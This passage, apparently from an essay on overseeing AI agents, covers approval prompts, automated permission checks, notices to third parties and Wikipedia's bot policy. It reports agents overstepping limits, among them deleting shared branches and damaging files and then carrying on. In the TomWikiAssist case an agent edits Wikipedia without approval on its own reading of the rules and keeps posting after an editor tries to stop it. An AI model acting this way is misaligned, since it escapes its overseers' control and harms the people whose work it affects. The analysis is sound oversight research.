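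Running totals pose the same difficulty. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. Each purchase may look valid to the shop that receives it, even when the fourth one takes the total over the limit. To solve this problem, EMVCo (2026), the body that manages the specifications for EMV card payments, published a draft framework on 1 September. It proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer in which payment companies can register and look up what a consumer has authorised. This would give them a common running total but also put a great deal of information about people's shopping in one place.

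*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a gap that remains even when every company keeps accurate records. Suppose a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The agent's provider has the instruction, the shop has an order from the user's account, and the payment service has the charge. Nothing connects these records, because the instruction not to buy never left the provider's system. Luitel proposes a signed record of the task's limits and a reference number that accompanies every request. The shop would check the limits at checkout and refuse the sale, and the user would get a plain receipt explaining that the agent had tried to buy without permission.

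AP2 provides some of these parts, but its specification doesn't cover how companies resolve disputes, how long they keep the evidence, how anyone retrieves it, or how one shopping agent can pass its authority to another. The protocol is still a pre-release version. Google has given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its work on passkeys, whose working groups are developing common standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*.

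Even a finished payment standard would not have protected Yue's emails. Biometric Update's article on Emily points to a more general building block, Rich Authorization Requests, which lets software request permission for one action on one resource instead of broad access. Organisations still have to decide what a user may delegate, and the receiving system has to enforce those limits.

### Telling the people who did not give the task

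Payment mandates record the consent of the person who pays, so even a flawless one would not have protected Tom. An operator can warn an affected party in advance if it knows who they are, can reach them and can afford to wait. In Tom's case, the airline might have written to him the evening before:

"A travel agent acting for Maria has asked us to cancel your seat on tomorrow's 9:10 flight. We will keep your seat unless you agree to the cancellation by 20:00. You can object or complain to the company that runs the agent, at this address."

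If Tom doesn't reply, the agent should not go ahead, because he would lose something that is already his. For a colleague whose meeting moves by half an hour, a notice with time to object is probably enough. If everyone affected by a calendar change had to approve it, people would struggle to rearrange meetings, with or without an agent.

An advance warning is sometimes harmful or impossible. If a bank's agent is about to block an account that a fraudster has taken over, a warning sent to that account gives the fraudster time to empty it. The genuine customer should instead hear immediately after the block, through a channel the fraudster does not control, because delay leaves fewer ways to put things right. An agent that publishes a post can't warn its readers in advance because it can't know who they will be. A separate notice before an email wouldn't be useful to the recipient, so the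 email itself has to disclose that an agent sent it and who is responsible.

Privacy limits what these notices can contain. Tom's notice needs the seat, the deadline and a contact, but not the reason for the cancellation. Similarly, AP2 requires the agent to show merchants only the user's limits that are relevant to the purchase. The airline is also a better sender than the agent's operator because it already has Tom's contact details, whereas the agent might have to search Maria's mailbox for them.

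Maria may have good reasons to keep her plans private. Someone leaving an abusive partner, for example, may need to cancel her half of a shared trip without alerting him. The agent has no reason to notify him if the cancellation affects only her seat. If it would also cancel his, splitting the booking first is safer because it protects his seat without revealing her plans.

The reference number in such a notice should contain no names or account details. Luitel recommends that companies track a task with a short-lived number visible only to those taking part, because even a random number can link someone's activity across services. This is sensible for the companies, but Tom may not complain until weeks later, when that number may no longer be valid. The operator could give him a separate number that remains valid for as long as he can complain, and cite the relevant clause of its transparency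 record next to that number.

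## What people do when they are asked to approve

A notice can fail even when it gives the right person the right facts before the commit point, because that person may approve the action without reading the notice. Several 2026 studies examined how often this happens among programmers and people outside the software industry.

### One dangerous command in a long session

The largest study comes from Anthropic, which ran it before making an automated check the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. They answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

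The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Given the same commands, the automated check, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the check allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
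|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both would have caught 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the check alone. Testers might have read more carefully if they had seen only a few prompts, but the experiment didn't test this.

Testers also got worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Some of the decline may reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position.

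Security researchers, who studied this sort of decline long before AI agents existed, call it *habituation*. People pay less attention to a prompt the more often they have seen similar ones. A 2012 study of Android phones found that users paid limited attention to the permissions apps requested and often didn't understand them. A large field study of browser warnings followed in 2013, and such work showed that a warning's presentation affects how people respond. A 2015 brain-scan study found that habituation was weaker when a warning kept changing its appearance. *Let the Agent Do It?*, which reviews this research, concludes that showing people a prompt does not ensure that they understand the request or think about its consequences.

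The 13.6% rate may not hold for all users. Anthropic sells Claude Code and promotes auto mode as a way for the agent to work longer without interruption, so it had an interest in the result. It also chose the dangerous commands. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose only copy of a month's work is on the machine. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell whether the few who said no had spotted the danger or were just cautious. Still, most of these objections can't explain a gap as large as 800 to 6.

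Anthropic's usage data are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many click by reflex. But most prompts are for harmless actions, and if three in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, so they are willing to say no, but they may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, rather than because they noticed a danger.

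Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. A model also did the grading.

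### When people write the rules beforehand

People might do better to decide in advance what an agent may do than to answer prompts as it works. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 American residents who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included dealing with an inbox and a trip to the airport. The participant's instructions required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were *overreach*, meaning that they went beyond the task. These included reading recent bank transactions, buying a $25 lounge pass and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

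| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Who decided | The participant, on all 18 actions | A model allowed 8 actions and referred 10 to the participant | The participant chose *allow*, *ask* or *never* for four kinds of action |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
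| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the advance rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action, with a plausible range of 8.1 to 32.1 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time.

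The rules protected people so poorly mainly because most of them left the decision to a prompt. Participants chose *ask* for 114 of their 140 rules, *never* for 16 and *allow* for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at the prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an *allow* rule. The clearest case is private data. None of the required actions involved reading it, so a *never* rule would not have blocked any of them, but 23 of 35 participants chose *ask*. Before the simulated day began, Yan also asked participants about particular actions. Participants later approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had said the agent should never take.

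People in the rules group approved 67% of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Selection explains part of the gap, since people who chose *never* no longer saw the prompt. It can't explain all of it, because more overreach went ahead in the rules group overall. Perhaps participants assumed that their own rules had already screened out anything serious, but the experiment wasn't designed to explain this.

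In the automated review group, the model referred all seven overreach actions in this small scripted test to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

An action can overreach without doing harm. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Among participants who approved actions one at a time, 88% allowed it, and many real users would be glad of it. The day was also imaginary, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. Yan recruited some extra participants for the rules group alone, which weakens the random assignment, but the result was similar without them. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so an operator can't use satisfaction with an approval screen as evidence that the screen protects anyone.

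### What developers say they do

Developers who use agents at work do have something at stake, and many report similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 of them in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of the respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one of the seven types of action in the survey without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

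Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Code review is a different check from action approval, since a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code the developer later inspects.

Developers who knew about the risks didn't report taking more care either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review, for six of the seven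 types. This partly answers the objection that Anthropic's testers had nothing to lose. However, the answers are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions, excluding many that were completed suspiciously fast. Approving a familiar, harmless command without reading it can also be sensible.

*Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, gives a slightly more flattering picture. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of having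 an agent. Another described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away.

Even people who do check can miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents' work that contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. So telling reviewers to check again whenever they feel unsure isn't enough.

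### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports show what happens when approval fails on a real computer, which surveys and experiments don't. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The researchers left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses that hadn't yet caused known harm. They labelled the first 100 by hand, had an agent label the full set, then reviewed its work.

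User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, so there was no prompt to read. In 31, there was a prompt but it gave the user too little information. (The two counts overlap.) Faults in the model or in the harness were more common than either. Where the researchers could tell whether the files were recoverable, some or all of them were permanently lost in 40% of cases. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases.

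These numbers can't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than prompting, because people post about disasters but not about the prompts that prevented them, and nobody knows how many sessions of each kind took place. The reports do show that users who give up on prompts can suffer serious losses, and many users give up. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

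### Problems that closer reading would not solve

The 31 uninformative prompts are a different problem from fatigue. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, which the command doesn't show. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. In one project, the command removes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another the same command deletes the source code and its entire history, because a file elsewhere in the project defines "clean" differently. Many products give even less information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* mentions prompts that ask only whether to allow "this action".

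Prompts that each cover one action also hide violations that span several actions. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a file and then publishes the file. Fatigue makes these violations harder to catch, because noticing the pattern at the third prompt requires remembering the first.

Some people affected by an agent's action never see the prompt, such as Tom, whose seat Maria's agent cancelled. None of the experiments above measured how well prompts protect these people. The participants judged actions on their own behalf, or on behalf of whoever was paying them, so even a 100% success rate would be little evidence that prompts protect outsiders.

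Finally, an approval can be used as evidence against the person who gave it. In Yan's experiment, a log of the rules group would record user consent for 90% of the overreach that went ahead, and an operator could cite that consent in a dispute. Developers seem aware of this risk. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, half said they sometimes accept code they don't really understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 46% feared being held responsible for such code.

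It seems unfair to hold only the user responsible for these approvals. If 86% of trained testers approve an obviously dangerous command, the operator should expect its customers to do the same, and the operator decides how many prompts they see and what those prompts contain. A primer published by the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argues that oversight should not be an individual user's burden. It lists four things that overseers need: knowledge of what the system can do, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and time to step in. An "Allow?" button with no other information gives the user some control but little of the other three.

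### Asking less often

The most obvious remedy is to send fewer prompts, but how well this works depends a lot on what replaces them. If a user clicks "always allow", nothing replaces them, and the user no longer oversees the later actions that the permission covers.

Zhong and colleagues built a better alternative, a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The agent can edit and delete without asking, because the original files stay untouched. After each command, it gets a summary of what changed and can go back to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews all the remaining changes together. The system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, such as those containing passwords, because reading can't be undone.

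Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks where a routine command secretly damaged files. In the other three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the job. One script, for instance, copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The changes were still waiting for the user's decision, so nothing had been lost yet. On 112 ordinary file tasks, the user had to step in 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9, and the success rate was about the same.

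These tests show that the system needs fewer decisions, but they don't show that people make better ones, because a program answered the prompts. The user also can't stop individual steps and has to find any remaining damage in one final list. That seems a good trade for files, but the approach doesn't help with payments or emails, because the agent can't deliver them while holding them in a private layer.

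### Approving the whole plan

Some products, such as the coding agent Devin, ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. This has some appeal because Claude Code's users reject plans 13 times as often as single actions, and a plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study with 17 experienced developers, found four ways in which they oversee an agent: planning together with it, setting limits in advance, watching it live, and reviewing its work later.

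The rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch more dangerous actions by reviewing them. No comparable experiment has tested how many people notice a dangerous step hidden in a plan. A plan also leaves out details that the agent settles only later. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The user would probably have approved a plan with the line "delete old branches". Someone who approves a plan doesn't review the individual steps, so an irreversible step still needs its own notice once the agent has settled the details.

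### Letting another model decide

Automated review has the strongest results of the four remedies. In Anthropic's experiment, it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did, and it isn't subject to fatigue. It is already replacing prompts on a large scale. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode is now the default on every plan.

Auto mode's check is less reliable on subtler cases, as the 17% miss rate in Anthropic's earlier tests showed. Anthropic could have made the check stricter by using only its fast first stage, which missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in those tests but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage removed most of the wrongful blocks but let more dangerous actions through. An operator that wants few interruptions has to accept some misses, and Anthropic made that choice for its users. *Measuring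 the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that were deliberately unclear about, for example, how far the agent could go. Yan reports that auto mode let some overreaching actions through.

The results of outside tests paid for by Anthropic look better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against the newest Claude models without auto mode, so the second result mostly reflects the models rather than auto mode.

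A check that reads only the text of a command can miss the same things as a person reading it. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called Caper that first runs the command inside a sealed copy of the project. A separate model then compares what the command did with the user's request. If the model rejects the result, the system restores the earlier copy. On 102 tasks with damage hidden inside an ordinary tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper wrongly blocked only 1.0% of harmless versions of the same tasks. It keeps the copy disconnected from the internet because it can't reverse anything that leaves the copy, so an agent can't test a bank transfer this way.

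Most automated systems pass some decisions back to a person. Auto mode does this after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, the agent stops. Passing a decision back helps only if the person judges it well, and in Yan's experiment people approved nearly half of the correctly flagged actions, allowing them to go ahead. For irreversible actions, an operator might do better to keep the block in place until someone with separate authority lifts it.

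Users give up seeing most of the agent's actions before they happen, and they get less practice at judging them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the less often an automated system fails, the less able its human supervisors are to catch the failures that remain. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is reasonable advice, but testers caught the dangerous command only about one time in six, even when they met it early in a session.

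### Making people pay attention

The remaining option is to keep the person and try to make them more attentive. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of showing an agent's steps. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Hossain and colleagues had more success with notices organised around an action's consequence, though their volunteers still approved about a quarter of the bad requests.

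Learning from past clicks is riskier. Yan suggests that if someone keeps approving messages to the same recipient, the system could propose a narrow rule for that recipient, which the user would have to confirm. This would cut repetition. But *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference, and a tired user may confirm the rule as automatically as they approved the messages. The system should probably propose such rules when the user isn't in the middle of a task.

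*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests more demanding measures for organisations: planting known errors among the requests, tracking how often each reviewer disagrees with the agent, and removing output targets that discourage scrutiny. Planted errors directly measure whether reviewers catch bad requests. Anthropic's swapped prompt was a test of this kind, and an operator could run a version on its own staff, as long as the planted command can never execute. The test wouldn't need many planted errors. A reviewer who normally catches half of all dangerous requests would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time, so five straight misses are a good reason to stop relying on that reviewer.

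There is little evidence yet on whether such tests make people more careful with agents' requests or just better at spotting the tests. The tests also take up working time, and people use agents largely to save time. Planted errors would be absurd for a travel agent like Maria's, which asks one customer a few questions a month. They make more sense in a bank or a hospital, where the same employees approve requests all day and the organisation is able to give them fewer requests.

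## Linking the record, the notice and the action log

A notice has to be short, and hardly anyone opens a transparency record before something goes wrong. An operator can reduce both problems by citing in each notice the clause of the record that governs the action.

The record holds whatever stays the same from one action to the next, such as who must agree to a cancellation and where to complain, so the notice needs only the facts of the case. The notice puts the relevant clause in front of people who would never have searched for it, which is what participants in the BritainThinks study wanted from a first tier. The action log holds the evidence of whether the operator followed that clause.

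### Seven steps and their data

| Step | What happens | Data to store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define | The operator writes a rule for an action class into the record | Record version and dates of validity, clause number, action class, who must approve, who else must hear of it, what nobody can undo, complaints contact |
| 2. Match | The harness assigns a proposed action to a clause | Action identifier, task reference, exact call, record version and clause, facts that decided the match |
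| 3. Notify | The people concerned receive the facts and the citation | Recipients, text shown, time, deadline, record version and clause |
| 4. Decide | Someone approves, changes or refuses the action | Who decided and in what role, choice, time, expiry of the approval |
| 5. Act | The tool checks the call against the approval and runs it | Result of the check, time, outcome, other companies' reference numbers |
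| 6. Report | The operator completes the log entry and sends receipts | The same action identifier on each, and what each recipient may see |
| 7. Correct | Someone compares the outcome with the clause | Action identifier, the discrepancy, who must resolve it, number of the new record version |

Existing proposals already include many of these fields. Luitel wants a shop to log the agent, the task reference, the rule it checked, the time, the decision and the outcome. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, would start logging earlier. They would store the agent's objectives, permissions, configuration and policies when it receives its task, because any of these may have changed by the time someone complains. They illustrate their design with an email agent but haven't tested it in use. The linked design also cites a public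 clause, whereas the rule in Luitel's scheme is the user's own limit for one task, which an outsider couldn't look up.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step. If the harness stores only a clause number, a reviewer can't tell why it chose that clause. The sample log from Cheng and colleagues is better because it contains the approval rule as four settings (who approves, what, when and through which channel) and the reason the software treated the condition as met (the log showed a finished email at 08:24:37). As with a notice, the facts should come from the booking system, not the agent. If no clause fits, the harness should hold the action until a person has looked at it.

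The table adds a task reference to the action identifier because one task can involve several actions. Luitel stresses that a task reference grants no authority, so a tool must never accept it as proof of permission. The identifiers must also stay the same over time. Luitel's doctoral research followed organisations through years of data breach records, and whenever an identifier changed or failed to match, an organisation's history split into several incomplete ones.

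### A cancellation for two travellers

Suppose Ines has paid an airline €412 for two non-refundable seats to Rome, one for herself and one for her brother Karim. Three days before the flight, she writes to the airline's customer service agent that she can't make Friday and would like to cancel the booking. The agent prepares a call that would cancel both seats. Version 4.1 of the airline's transparency record, in force since 1 December 2026, contains this clause:

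> 5.3 Cancelling non-refundable seats. The agent may prepare a cancellation but needs approval to carry it out. The person who made the booking must first see every passenger's name, the money lost and any way to cancel fewer seats. Every other adult passenger must agree to lose their own seat. A passenger who does not answer within 24 hours keeps their seat. The airline puts cancelled seats back on sale at once and cannot promise to restore them. Any passenger can complain under clause 9, with or without an account.

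The harness matches the call to clause 5.3 because the booking system lists a non-refundable fare and two adults. Ines receives this notice:

> Cancel both seats to Rome on Friday 15 January?
>
> Passengers: you and Karim. You paid €412 and would get back €58 in airport taxes. We cannot promise to restore the seats.
>
> You can cancel only your own seat instead and get back €29.
>
> Karim has to agree before we cancel his seat (rule 5.3, version 4.1).
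>
> If you do not answer by 18:00, you both keep your seats.
>
> Cancel both / Cancel only mine / Keep both. Action NA-2291

Ines chooses to cancel both because she assumes Karim won't go alone. Karim then gets a shorter notice with the same action identifier and rule, but not her reasons. He refuses. The harness closes NA-2291 and prepares a new call for Ines's seat only. Her earlier approval doesn't cover this call, so she gets a second notice, which she approves. The log entry reads:

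| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action identifier | NA-2292, replacing NA-2291, which Karim refused at 12:40 |
| Task reference | T-880 |
| Agent | Customer service agent, version 2.7 |
| Rule | Record version 4.1, clause 5.3 |
| Reason for the match | Non-refundable fare, two adults (source: booking system) |
| Call | Cancel seat 14A on 15 January, leave 14B |
| Notice | Sent to Ines at 12:41, copy stored |
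| Decision | Ines approved at 12:55 |
| Execution | Call matched the approval; airline released seat 14A at 12:55 |
| Outcome | Refund of €29 ordered; Karim's seat moved to a booking of his own |

Ines's receipt confirms the refund. Karim's covers only what concerns him:

> You still have seat 14B to Rome on Friday 15 January, now under booking reference K7M2PD. We asked for your agreement because of rule 5.3 (version 4.1). If something is wrong, write to this address and quote NA-2292. You do not need an account.

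At the airport, Karim finds that the suitcase he paid for is missing from his new booking. He quotes the number, and the staff see in the log that the agent split the booking, which deleted the paid extras. Neither the notice nor clause 5.3 mentioned this. The airline restores the suitcase and publishes version 4.2, which warns that splitting a booking can remove extras. It should also repair the tool, and can then delete the warning.

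If the airline had published only the record, clause 5.3 would have been on its website while the agent cancelled both seats. Ines had no reason to look it up, and Karim didn't know about her request. He could have cited the clause afterwards, but his seat might already have gone to someone else.

With only the notices, Karim would probably still have kept his seat, but he couldn't have known whether the airline was required to ask him or just happened to. If, to speed up cancellations, the airline stopped asking other passengers the next month, there would be no published rule to compare with the new practice. Each notice would also have had to explain the complaints procedure. A good notice would still have been nearly as useful without the record for Ines's decision about her own seat.

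### How Wikipedia links a bot to its edits

Wikipedia follows several of these steps for bots, the programs its volunteers have long used to make repetitive edits. Under the May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy, an operator must get approval for each task before the bot starts, through a request that states precisely what the bot will do. Members of the Bot Approvals Group, who are volunteers with technical experience, usually allow a short supervised trial before they decide. Wikipedia keeps the closed request for later reference.

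The bot's user page serves as its transparency record. It must describe the bot's tasks, whether it runs automatically, and how often and how fast it edits. It must prominently identify the operator, who has to repair any damage. Each edit appears in the article's public history with a summary, which must be informative. If a bot edits on another user's instructions, it must verify who that user is and show the name publicly, usually as a link in the summary. A reader can therefore get from a changed sentence to the bot, its task and its operator in a few clicks.

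Under the policy, small fixes to a bot don't need new approval, but a completely new task usually does. Anyone can ask for a re-examination, which can end with new conditions or the loss of approval.

The main difference from the linked design is that nobody gets a notice before a bot changes their text. The summary arrives with the edit, which is usually good enough because other editors can restore the old version. For tasks where mistakes are likely, Wikipedia relies on restrictions instead. For example, unsupervised bots generally may not correct spelling, since the right spelling can depend on context.

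Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* is the record of a bot that detects and reverts vandalism, usually within seconds. The page names two operators, links to the bot's approval, and has a shutoff button for administrators, an error rate, and instructions for people whose edits the bot wrongly reverted. They can make the edit again, because the bot normally doesn't revert the same person on the same page twice in a day.

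In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), one such editor complained that the bot's warning was harsh and did not make clear that they could undo the revert. The advice they needed was public, but the warning didn't include it. The editor worried that trying again would make the bot treat them even more like a vandal, and they gave up on the reporting procedure because they found it daunting. A developer replied that the first warning is gentler and clearer, but that explaining the limit in later warnings would also help vandals.

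The error rate had a similar problem. During the trial, the developers set the bot to revert no more than 0.25% of good edits by mistake. Another editor worked out what that meant for people who received a warning, assuming that 10% of edits are vandalism and the bot catches 60% of it. Of 1,000 edits, the bot would correctly revert 60 and wrongly revert 0.25% of the 900 good ones, or 2.25, so about one revert in 28 would be a mistake. Both figures are right, but the second is more useful to someone deciding whether to dispute a warning.

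After further criticism, the developer made the bot more cautious and estimated the new error rate at about 0.1%. In a test, the bot reverted none of 963 good edits, although a true rate of 0.3% could have produced the same result. The user page now lists an error-rate limit of 0.1% and a catch rate of about 40% of vandalism. Under the same assumption about vandalism, roughly one revert in 45 would be wrong, before some extra filters reduce the number. Public discussion of the bot's published error rate and visible edits led the developer to change the bot, which is what the last step of the linked design is meant to achieve.

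### TomWikiAssist

In early March 2026, a Wikipedia account called TomWikiAssist was creating and editing articles on subjects such as AI safety. Volunteers flagged the writing as AI-generated on 6 March, according to *TomWikiAssist*, an article in the newsletter The Wikipedian based on Wikipedia's discussion pages. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude ran the account. The agent soon disclosed this on its user page and added, "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add."

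The newsletter describes this disclosure as unprompted. But on the agent's own blog, tom (2026), in *Being Flagged*, puts it after an editor's warning and concedes that it should have been there from the start. An administrator then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. The case looks like this against the bot policy:

| What the policy requires | What TomWikiAssist had |
|---|---|
| Approval before starting a task | None |
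| A clear sign that the account is automated | A statement added after the warning |
| A prominently identified operator | Editors had to ask who ran it |
| An operator who answers messages without using the bot's account | The agent answered from its own account |
| A public history of edits | Complete, because Wikipedia creates it automatically |

The user page accurately described the account, but its promise of responsibility meant little. An agent can't be made to repair articles, which is why the policy assigns that duty to the operator. In *The Interrogation*, tom (2026) reports that the operator set a general direction and reviewed no edits before they went live. The agent later gave a name for its operator on the discussion page, but The Wikipedian points out that an agent could also invent one. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026)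 reports that Bryan Jacobs, an executive at a financial technology firm, confirmed to the news site 404 Media that he ran the agent.

In *What the CrabbyRathbun Post Missed*, a post on the agent's blog, tom (2026) states that the agent knew a bot account needed approval but edited from an ordinary account on the theory that the rule didn't apply there. The policy contradicts this theory, because it lets administrators block any account that performs automated tasks without approval. Gizmodo quotes part of the post as a complaint about the block, but in context the passage leads up to this admission. The blog's posts are weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, since a language model wrote them afterwards and Jacobs said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. Still, the case illustrates why an agent shouldn't choose which rule applies to its own action, and in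 the linked design the harness matches actions to rules instead.

According to the blog, Jacobs thought Wikipedia should judge accounts by the quality of their edits. This view has some merit. The Wikipedian calls one of the articles a competent summary, and the blog claims that the editors' questions hardly touched on the edits. But the policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence, which even a good driver needs. Checking quality also takes volunteers' time, and an agent can use up a lot of it. In Adair (2026), *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu warns that an agent can run 24 hours a day and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a person. Lebleu, whom ForkLog identifies as the administrator who blocked TomWikiAssist, also proposed the stricter guideline that Wikipedia adopted on 20 March. It bans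 using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with narrow exceptions. The block came before the guideline and was based on the bot policy.

The lack of approval also made the agent harder to stop. Many approved bots have a stop button on their user page. An editor instead tried to stop TomWikiAssist by posting a string of characters intended to trigger Claude's safety features. The Wikipedian reports that the agent stopped posting the first time but not the second, and that the editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts. The agent then posted a complaint about the editor's conduct, and Wikipedia removed the agent's access to its own discussion page.

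The public history let editors trace the agent's work once they were suspicious, but nobody had examined its task before it started. In June, Jimmy Wales suggested that agents could instead alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, according to AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. A person would then decide whether to edit and be responsible for the edit under the existing rules.

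### Failures that remain, and new ones

Linking creates a risk that the notice cites an outdated rule. Suppose the airline replaces version 4.1 while Karim is still deciding. Before it acts, the harness should compare the version in his notice with the one in force, and ask him again if clause 5.3 has changed. Even a current version can contain old information. A copy of ClueBot NG's page with messages from December 2023 still lists a text parser as work in progress, 13 years after the developer mentioned an unfinished parser in the trial.

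A notice can also contradict the record. If Ines's notice promised that she could get her seat back within an hour, that would contradict clause 5.3, and the airline might later rely on whichever text suited it. The airline could prevent this by committing in the record to honour the version more favourable to the passenger. Generating both texts from the same data avoids most contradictions, but it copies any mistake into both. In the case of Karim's suitcase, the notice and the record matched, but both were incomplete.

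An operator can use a citation to excuse a poor notice. "Proceed under rule 5.3?" technically gives Ines access to everything, and the operator could argue that she should have followed the link. A simple test is whether she could still make the decision if the citation were removed. The names, the loss and the option to cancel one seat must therefore stay in the notice itself. A reviewer should judge only the text that was on her screen and disregard information behind a link.

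A citation can also make the wrong clause look like the right one. If the harness treated the removal of a passenger as a "booking change", the notice might accurately cite a clause that doesn't require Karim's consent, and the version number and fingerprint would pass every check. Someone has to compare samples of logged outcomes with the clauses the harness chose, especially when the outcome was irreversible and the clause was lenient.

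All this takes work, because a new tool or fare type can affect the clause, the matching and the notice. ClueBot NG's volunteers had trouble keeping up with much less work. In the trial discussion, a critic objected that its three operators were too busy to answer each report of a wrong revert. The developer complained that repeating explanations took time from improving the code. An operator with limited staff could start with the few action classes that nobody can undo.

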